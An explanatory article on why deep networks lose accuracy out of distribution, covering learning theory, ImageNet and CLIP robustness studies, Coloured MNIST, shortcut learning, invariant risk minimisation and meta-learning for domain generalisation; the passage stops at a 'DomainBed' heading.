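# Why deep networks fail on out-of-distribution tasks, and whether meta-learning repairs it

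## What tasks, distributions and meta-learning are

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. The trained network usually works well on new data that resembles those examples and less well on other data, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Examples include photographs from an unfamiliar camera, categories the network never had to tell apart, and a game with altered rules. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is one proposed remedy. A meta-learner trains on many small problems instead of one large one, so that it becomes good at learning a new problem from a handful of examples.

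### Ordinary training and its guarantee

Suppose the job is to recognise one person, Mary, in photographs. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter from a 1998 book that went online in 2020, uses this example to set out the standard theory. Each training example is a pair: an image x and a label y, which is 1 for Mary and 0 for anyone else. Some probability distribution P determines which pairs turn up and how often. The goal is a function h that makes few mistakes on average over P. Nobody knows P, though, and all there is to work with is a sample of m pairs. Ordinary training therefore picks the function with the lowest average error on the sample:

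$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of error (for example, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and H is the set of functions the procedure can choose from. For a deep network, each setting of the weights gives one function in H. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

Low error on the sample is worth having only if it carries over to fresh examples, and for yes-or-no labels Baxter quotes a typical theorem to that effect. If the m pairs are independent draws from P, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

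$$\mathrm{er}_P(h) \;\le\; \hat{\mathrm{er}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{32}{m}\left(d \ln\frac{2em}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

The left side is the true average error over P, and the first term on the right is the error on the sample. The VC dimension d measures how rich the set H is. Ignoring logarithms, the gap between the two errors shrinks like √(d/m). This guarantee is weak in practice. With d = 1,000, a million examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.52, and no error can exceed 1. Deep networks usually have a far larger d, and *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) describes bounds of this type as loose for deep learning. The theorem does not explain why deep networks do so well on fresh examples from P.

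The theorem applies only when the sample comes from P, the same distribution over which the error on the left is averaged. If the photographs at test time come from another distribution, the theorem no longer applies, however large m was. Two functions can agree on nearly everything that P produces and disagree everywhere else, and the training error gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

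### New inputs and new tasks

*Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, 2023) defines a task by its distribution of inputs p(x), the rule p(y|x) that links inputs to outputs, and its loss. Any of these can change between training and use, and which one changes makes a large difference.

When only p(x) changes, the task in the everyday sense stays the same. Pictures from another camera have different colours and noise, but a cat in them is still a cat. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) call this domain shift in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* and note that it reduces performance. A perfect cat detector would be unaffected, but training on a finite sample tends to produce an imperfect rule that happened to work on the old pictures.

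A change in the desired outputs is harder to handle. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using 80% of a set of pictures, with the rest held back for checking. Good results on the held-back pictures are evidence that the network has learned to tell cats from dogs rather than just memorised its training set, but they are no evidence that it can tell cats from horses. If its only outputs are "cat" and "dog", it cannot give a correct answer for a picture of a horse. The problem is worse if one task is to sort pictures by species and another is to sort the same pictures by whether the animal is indoors. A network with fixed weights and only the picture as input gives the same answer for both tasks, so it must get one of them wrong wherever they conflict. To get both right, it needs some information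 about which task it faces.

The two kinds of shift are hard to separate in practice, since swapping dogs for horses changes both the pictures and the labels. Hoppmann and Scholz count tasks with a changed set of possible inputs, as well as those with a changed loss, among the "out-of-domain tasks" on which a standard model generally fails. The distinction is still worth keeping because a better fixed function could in principle handle a new camera, but no fixed function can handle two conflicting tasks unless something in its input distinguishes them.

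Ordinary networks do have one way of taking in such information, which is fine-tuning: further training of the finished network on examples of the new task. If θ stands for the old weights, one step of it is

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, D_{\text{new}})$$

where D_new holds the new examples, the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error on them rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Vettoruzzo and colleagues describe an experiment with a pre-trained language model in which fine-tuning beat training from scratch on new collections of text, but generalised poorly when the new collection was very small. Very small collections are the situation that most work on meta-learning has in view.

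### Training for adaptation

Fine-tuning starts from whatever weights the earlier training happened to leave, and nothing in that training rewarded weights that would be easy to adapt. Meta-learning puts the adaptation inside the training. It needs a task distribution p(T), a source from which the procedure can draw one task after another. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a task T from p(T), and from it two separate sets of examples, a support set S and a query set Q.
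2. Adapt to the task using S alone.
3. Score the adapted model on Q.
4. Change whatever all the tasks share, so that the score after adaptation improves.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and the repetition of the whole round is the outer loop. Writing ω for what the tasks share and A_ω(S) for the model that comes out of adaptation on S, the objective is

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(S,Q) \sim T}\; L\big(A_{\omega}(S),\, Q\big)$$

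Hoppmann and Scholz's example has many species but only ten labelled pictures of each. Eight pictures are too few to train a classifier properly from scratch. But telling cats from dogs and telling cats from horses both involve finding the animal in the picture and attending to its ears, nose and outline, and ω can store what the tasks have in common. After the outer loop finishes, ω stays fixed and is tested on tasks that were not used in training, each with its own support set and query set.

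The separate query set prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the support set, but it does not prevent a different failure that Hospedales and colleagues call memorisation. If one function solves every training task without using the support set, the outer loop does not train the model to adapt, and the model fails on the first task that requires adaptation.

Methods differ mainly in step 2. Gradient-based meta-learners adapt by taking ordinary gradient steps from a learned starting point. The best known is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), from 2017. Black-box meta-learners are networks that read the support set as part of their input and answer the query without changing their weights. Vettoruzzo and colleagues cite work that treats language models learning a task from a prompt as a special case of this. Metric-based meta-learners learn a measure of similarity and label each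 query by the support examples it most resembles. The choice of method may matter for out-of-distribution tasks, since Hospedales and colleagues report that black-box methods usually generalise to them less well than methods that adapt by optimisation.

### From a thesis in 1987 to a theorem about tasks

Meta-learning is older than the networks that now use it. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and that there was no reason to stop at one such level. The strategies would operate on themselves under a kind of evolutionary pressure. He conceded that this was unlikely to succeed on the weak computers of the time, and offered the thesis more as inspiration than as practical guidance. In the 1990s,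 Sebastian Thrun at Carnegie Mellon University ran a more modest test on object recognition, in which several methods that carried over knowledge from earlier tasks all generalised more accurately from less data.

Hospedales and colleagues take their working definition of learning to learn from Thrun and Pratt's (1998) introduction to *Learning to Learn*, the book that includes Baxter's chapter. A learner learns to learn if its performance on tasks from a given family improves with the number of tasks it has seen, whereas an ordinary learner improves with the number of examples of a single task. The theory's guarantees are limited to tasks from that family.

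Baxter's theorem shows how. It assumes an environment, a probability distribution over tasks, which Baxter calls Q (nothing to do with the query set). The learner receives n tasks drawn from the environment and m examples of each. From these it chooses a set of functions H, for example all the functions that one can build on a particular set of visual features. The error of H in the environment, er_env(H), is the error of the best function in H for each task, averaged over tasks. If n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ every H on offer satisfies

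$$\mathrm{er}_{\text{env}}(H) \;\le\; \hat{\mathrm{er}}(H) + \varepsilon$$

where the first term on the right is the corresponding average on the training tasks. This is the earlier guarantee with tasks in the place of examples. Minka and Picard, in *Learning How to Learn is Learning With Point Sets*, put the relation in one line: learning to learn is ordinary learning from sets of points rather than from points.

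The price is a large number of tasks. Baxter requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{288}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{8C}{\delta}$$

where C grows with the variety of function sets on offer. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is some 146,000 tasks even in the trivial case C = 1, though Baxter did little to tighten the constants. In return, the number of examples needed per task can fall as the number of tasks rises, at best in proportion to 1/n.

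Even with enough tasks, Baxter's theorem bounds only the average error, so the error on some tasks may be very high. The theorem limits only how common such tasks are. If the bound on the average error is 0.05, then at most one task in ten has an error of 0.5 or more. The theorem also concerns the best function in H, which a learner with five examples may fail to find. The one in ten is a share of the tasks that the environment produces, and there is no bound for a task from elsewhere. Newer theory keeps this structure. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* describes the field's bounds as resting on two levels of sampling, first of tasks and then of data within each task.

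In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) call an evaluation in-distribution if the distribution of training tasks, P_tr, is the same as the distribution of test tasks, P_te, and out-of-distribution if they differ. A task can therefore be new to the model and still be in-distribution. In one of their examples, each task is to pick out photographs of shoes that have a certain pair of attributes. They drew 1,000 training tasks at random, and 16 of the attribute pairs in the test tasks never appeared among them. The evaluation was still in-distribution because the training and test pairs came from the same distribution.

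The definition also covers a wide range of shifts, from a change in how often familiar tasks appear at test time to a test made of tasks the training source could never have produced. Only the latter tasks are novel in the sense people usually mean when they ask whether a machine can handle something new. Hospedales and colleagues give a realistic case in between, in which a model learns to learn from everyday photographs and then has to work on medical images. They describe this as the domain-shift problem recurring at the level of tasks. Setlur and colleagues add that much of the theory assumes the same task distribution for training and testing, while the popular image benchmarks use different ones.

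### The claim that deep networks need meta-learning

*A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (Peng, 2020) describes meta-learning as suited to situations that require good predictions on out-of-distribution tasks. According to Peng, deep networks mostly lack a built-in way of doing this and gain the ability only inside a meta-learning framework. Peng cites no experiment there. In the next paragraph, Peng acknowledges that meta-learning typically assumes some similarity between tasks, and suggests modelling that similarity explicitly to relax the assumption.

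The claim has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that standard deep networks fail on out-of-distribution tasks, and Hoppmann and Scholz still say much the same in 2026. Measuring this failure requires comparing scores inside and outside the training distribution, and stating whether the inputs or the task changed.

Peng also attributes the failure to the lack of a mechanism for adapting. The network may instead have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, or its training data may have been too narrow. Fine-tuning also complicates Peng's explanation, because it is a mechanism for adapting that any ordinary network can use.

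The meta-learning objective above trains a model to adapt, but only to tasks from p(T), and Baxter's guarantee covers only those tasks. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the model can adapt to other tasks. A fair experiment needs test tasks from outside the training distribution and, as a control, an ordinary network with comparable training data that may fine-tune on the same few examples. Hospedales and colleagues observed in 2020 that many of the field's big successes were within narrow families of tasks. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) finds that existing methods still struggle to carry their strategies over to different types of task, and proposes training on much larger collections of datasets, much as ordinary deep learning replaced hand-made features with more data.

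## Image classifiers tested on photographs from a new source

Image classification is a clean test of the first part of Peng's claim, that standard deep networks fail outside their training distribution, because the pictures can change while the task stays the same. Researchers train a classifier on one collection of photographs, then measure its accuracy on held-back pictures from that collection and on pictures of the same categories from elsewhere. The difference between the two accuracies is the out-of-distribution gap. Most of this work starts from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of the photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

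### How large the gap is

A second test set built by the same procedure as the first introduces only a mild shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built one for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals and gave crowd workers the original instructions for choosing the valid ones. All the classifiers they tested did worse on the resulting 10,000 images than on the old test set, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and that of the older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

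Chance cannot explain this drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point. A decade of tuning models against the same old test set does not seem to explain it either, because the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. But Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that people can match their ImageNet accuracy on the new set.

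Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, changed the pictures much more. Photographs on the web tend to show objects in their usual places and from their usual angles, and a classifier can exploit that. They therefore asked thousands of crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation chosen at random, so that a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The final dataset has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, the performance of six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45%. Fine-tuning on ObjectNet images, which the dataset's rules normally forbid, brought only small gains.

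*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) disputes how much of this drop comes from pose and background. It argues that the drop might arise simply because ImageNet models learn from pictures of single objects, while Barbu and colleagues tested them on whole scenes. Barbu and colleagues had tried to keep the scenes simple, with the object near the centre and rarely hidden, so this difference probably explains only part of the drop. Even so, the 40–45% drop does not measure the effect of unfamiliar poses alone.

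Researchers constructed both test sets, whereas *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the shift arises in practice. In one, a model classifies land use from satellite images. The training images predate the test images and cover several regions of the world. In the paper's example, a model classifies 55.3% of images correctly in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa. The training set includes African images, so the model is doing much worse on a region within the training distribution.

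In another of the ten datasets, the model has to detect tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set, and the hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models on this dataset. Those with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one, so a developer could not have used the first figure to tell which of these models would work at the new hospital.

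Koh and colleagues chose these datasets for their large gaps in performance, so the datasets do not show how often a shift does harm. Koh and colleagues also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations.

### What theory guarantees

The guarantee for ordinary training in the previous section lapses as soon as the test distribution differs from P. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a replacement for yes-or-no labels. Let P be the training distribution and P′ the new one. For every function h in the set H,

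$$\mathrm{er}_{P'}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{er}_{P}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P,P') + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on the training distribution. The last, λ, is the combined error on P and P′ of the function that does best on both together. The middle term measures the distance between the two distributions as functions in H register it:

$$d(P,P') = 2 \max_{h,g \in H} \Big| \Pr_{P}[h(x)\neq g(x)] - \Pr_{P'}[h(x)\neq g(x)] \Big|$$

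The distance is large when two functions in H agree on almost all the old pictures and disagree on many of the new ones. The proof of the bound compares h with the best joint function, h*. On the new pictures, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new pictures exceeds their rate on the old ones by at most half the distance, and on the old pictures they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and half the distance gives the bound.

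Researchers can estimate the distance from unlabelled pictures, essentially by training a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. The term λ accounts for changes in the task itself. If two tasks conflict, such as sorting the same pictures by species and by setting, λ is large and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

For deep networks the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose the training error is 5%, and H contains two functions that disagree on 2% of the old pictures and 50% of the new ones. Half the distance is then at least 0.48, so the bound allows an error of 53% or more, which is worse than guessing. If H is rich enough to separate the two sources perfectly, the middle term is 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Miller and colleagues add that such a bound can closely predict accuracy on new data only if that accuracy is nearly the same as on the old data. In their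 experiments the two accuracies were often far apart, yet one predicted the other very well.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the remade ImageNet test set, and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. More training data from the same source, longer training or a different network moved a model along the line but not off it.

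The fit is best after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 95% to 97.5% is as large a step as going from 50% to about 62%.

The line changes what counts as robustness. A better classifier usually scores higher on the new pictures too, simply because it is better. Fang and colleagues therefore use a measure called effective robustness, the distance above the line:

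$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{P'}(f) - b\big(\mathrm{acc}_{P}(f)\big)$$

Here b is the line fitted to ordinary models. For the remade ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues fitted it without the probit scale, as 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. ResNet-152 has an old accuracy of 78.3%, so the line predicts 66.7% on the new set. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. For AlexNet the line predicts 42.5% and the actual score was 44.0%, so its effective robustness is 1.5 points. ResNet-152 is 23 points more accurate than AlexNet on the new pictures, but it is no more robust by this measure.

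Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a toy model in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a and their spread by g, and pushes the clouds in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, they prove that with high probability

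$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{P'}) \approx \frac{a}{g}\, \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{P})$$

The random push hardly matters because, in so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. With a/g = 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 70% falls to 64%. Additional training data from elsewhere could carry information about the direction of the shift, and a model trained on it may end up above the line.

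The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not appear in the hospital data, or in a test where Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Where the linear relation holds, better ordinary training raises accuracy on new pictures but does not remove the gap between accuracy on familiar and new ones.

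### CLIP and the pictures on the web

The first models to rise far above the line were trained without a meta-learning objective. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Training moves the internal representation of each image towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana", one per category, and picks the closest. The list of phrases specifies the task, and the weights stay fixed.

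The ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on seven shifted test sets as on ImageNet. CLIP models shrank the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the shifted sets by up to 75%. One CLIP model with 63.4% accuracy on ImageNet scored 56.0% on the remade test set. Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts 50.2% for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so this model's effective robustness, its accuracy above the prediction, is nearly six points.

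Adapting CLIP to ImageNet undid most of this advantage. When its developers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training pictures, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a milder loss, with robustness reduced by fine-tuning but still significant. CLIP also learned poorly from a few examples, needing 16 labelled pictures per category to match the ImageNet accuracy it had reached with none. Adaptation alone is therefore not a remedy, since adapting to the wrong distribution can reduce robustness.

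*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on shifts other than natural ones like those above. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, CLIP reached only 88% accuracy, less than a simple linear classifier trained on raw pixels. CLIP's developers found almost no similar images in its training data. They concluded that CLIP sidesteps brittle generalisation by training on so much data that nearly everything counts as in-distribution, and they called it naive to hope that this covers every case.

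### Variety, or pictures like the test

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, where the images came from, the use of text in training, the phrases used at test time, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained two kinds of model on them, one with captions, as CLIP is trained, and one with ordinary category labels. Both fell on the same line. They then trained a model on about 15 million more varied Flickr pictures, first on the images alone and then with crude labels found by searching the captions for category names. It was about as robust as CLIP. Because earlier work had shown that more images from the same source do not help, Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the greater diversity of its training images.

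But a collection that diverse may contain pictures much like the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using about 200 million web images plus ImageNet. For each picture in a test set of sketches, they removed every training image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training picture did. They removed 8.3 million images and retrained CLIP, and its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for ImageNet models gives about 14% at that level of ImageNet accuracy, so the similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

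The filter had a hole in it. It removed a sketch of a dog if the test set had a similar one, but left sketches of other things. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 11 million sketches, paintings and other drawn images had survived. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions, and used it to build a training set of 57 million photographs. They also cleaned the test sets of misplaced images. CLIP models trained from scratch on three sets of equal size gave these accuracies:

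| Training set (57 million images) | Test photographs | Test renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on them dropped by more than half. The proportional drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing style. Most of CLIP's apparent skill with unfamiliar drawing styles came from training on drawings.

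Training on varied photographs still seems to help with new photographs, although a new style of image mostly has to be in the training data. On ObjectNet, whose photographs have odd poses, backgrounds and viewpoints, the photographs-only model was as far above the line as a CLIP model trained on the unfiltered web images. In the 2023 experiment, removing the training images closest to ObjectNet's lowered accuracy on it by only about a quarter of a point.

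All these figures come from models built between 2012 and 2024, so none covers a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The satellite images were still used as a test in 2025, for instance in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025). Repeating the photographs-only experiment on a leading model would mean sorting its training images by style and retraining it from scratch, which outsiders cannot do when the developer keeps the data private. A high score on sketches or odd viewpoints would not show that the model can handle unfamiliar kinds of images, because it may have trained on many pictures of the same kind.

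## Coloured digits: why low training error does not settle what is learned

Testing a classifier on photographs from a new source shows how much accuracy it loses, but seldom which features it relied on. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built an artificial problem, Coloured MNIST, in which they controlled the features. They took the greyscale handwritten digits of MNIST, labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, and then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each picture red or green so that the colour matched the resulting label (red for 1, green for 0) in 90% of cases in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set.

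A classifier can go by the colour or by the shape of the digit, with these accuracies:

| Rule | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Both training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM minimises the average error on the pooled training pictures, so it selects the colour rule, which fails on the test set. Combining colour and shape does not help, because the best guess still follows colour when the two conflict. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 21% of the training pictures, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 11%.

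A small network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets but 17.1% on the test set, where random guessing would give 50%. The 2.4 points of training accuracy above 85% probably come from memorising some of the flipped labels. A network given only grey versions of the pictures scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set, so a network of this kind can learn the shapes.

More pictures from the same two sources would not help, because the colour rule would still have the lower error. Testing on held-out pictures from those sources would not reveal the problem either. Peng's explanation, that deep networks fail because they lack a mechanism for adapting, does not fit this case well. A function that ignores colour does equally well on all three sets without adapting, but ERM does not select it.

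### Shortcuts, simplicity and random seeds

The colour rule is a shortcut, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many others. In one example, a pneumonia detector for X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

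A network can learn a shortcut even when it is no more accurate than the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Rules based on location, shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training data, so which one the network learns depends on its design and the training procedure. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the location rule.

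Training also tends strongly towards the simplest feature available, as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. In one experiment, each picture had either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. Randomly swapping the digits between pictures left the trained networks unable to separate the classes at all, while swapping the photographs changed almost nothing, so the networks had ignored the cars and trucks. In other artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones, and averaging several networks did not fix this.

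The evidence from artificial data is limited. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write that earlier work relied on such data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than the networks used in practice.

Even the random numbers used in training can affect what a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy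 on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data but may behave differently on other data.

The seed matters much less for some shifts. On ObjectNet, the photographs of objects in odd poses and places, the copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so an unlucky seed explains very little of the drop.

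D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data, which is the problem in Coloured MNIST. If a procedure is underspecified, some training runs may happen to produce a better rule without losing ordinary accuracy, and a suitable extra test can identify them. In Coloured MNIST, a network that classifies by shape loses 10 points of training accuracy, so training can favour the better rule only if it takes account of something besides the average error.

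### Invariant risk minimisation

Pooling the two training sets discards a useful fact, namely that colour matches the label at different rates in the two sets while shape matches it at the same rate. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, keeps the sets apart. Each set is a domain, meaning one source of examples for the same task. IRM divides the network into a representation Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier w on top, and requires that the same w be the best possible classifier in every training domain:

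$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

Here R_e is the average loss in domain e. Suppose Φ keeps only the colour. The best classifier for the first training set gives a red picture a 90% chance of having label 1, and the best for the second gives it 80%. No single w is best in both, so the constraint excludes this Φ. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best classifier in both sets gives the label indicated by the shape a 75% chance, so the constraint holds.

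The exact problem is hard to solve because each change in Φ requires a new search for the best classifiers. The practical version therefore fixes w at the number 1 and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The penalty for a domain is zero when scaling the network's outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that domain. The setting λ sets the weight of the penalty. On Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set. The test score was about 50 points above ERM's and six below the greyscale network's. IRM requires a record of which training set each picture came from, but does not require anyone to specify that colour is the misleading feature.

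This success may depend on having only one misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while the relation of d others changes between domains. If the inputs are a linear mixture of all these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the changing features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the right one. Coloured MNIST has two training domains and one changing feature, but photographs can differ in lighting, background, camera and much else, and the usual datasets have only a few domains.

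Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear mixtures, some predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves correctly on the training domains, but acts like ERM on a domain far enough from them. If the correlations reverse there, as the correlation between colour and label does in Coloured MNIST, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. However, training might not find such a predictor.

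The practical version of IRM can also do worse than ERM, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows. The paper reduces Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one setting, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% at test. Even with unlimited data, the test loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the practical version. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the practical version did worse only because its confidence was misplaced. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to a different coloured MNIST, with two colours per label, and found it no better than ERM, although training on greyscale pictures worked perfectly.

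### Simulating a shift with meta-learning

Meta-learning can also use the differences between training domains, but the usual kind adapts to labelled examples of each new task, and here the test domain supplies none. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, therefore kept the two-level training and dropped the adaptation at test time. Their method, Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization (MLDG), simulates a change of domain at every step of training:

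1. Split the training domains into two groups.
2. Take a trial gradient step that lowers the loss F on the first group.
3. Measure the loss G on the second group with the new weights.
4. Update the original weights so as to lower both losses.

With θ for the weights, α for the size of the trial step and β for the importance of the second group, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; \min_{\theta} \; F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\theta) \cdot \nabla G(\theta)$$

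The approximation is accurate for small α. Its last term favours weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a change that helps one group of domains also helps the other. After training, the network classifies pictures from the new domain without further updates.

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, which contains 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four test styles, MLDG scored 70.0% and ordinary training on the pooled styles scored 67.2%. With α set to zero, which removes the trial step, the score was 67.9%, so the simulated shift added about two points. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, MLDG averaged 165 points out of a possible 200 on unseen pole lengths. A single policy trained on all the training lengths together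 averaged 97, but the results varied greatly between runs.

The method can help only if the simulated shift resembles the real one, and in Coloured MNIST it does not. Suppose MLDG takes the trial step on the 90% set and checks the result on the 80% set. The colour rule still scores 80% on the check and the shape rule 75%, so the objective favours colour just as ERM does. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024), a survey of such methods, lists too little diversity in the training tasks and too large a distance to the new domain as two of the main challenges.

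### DomainBed

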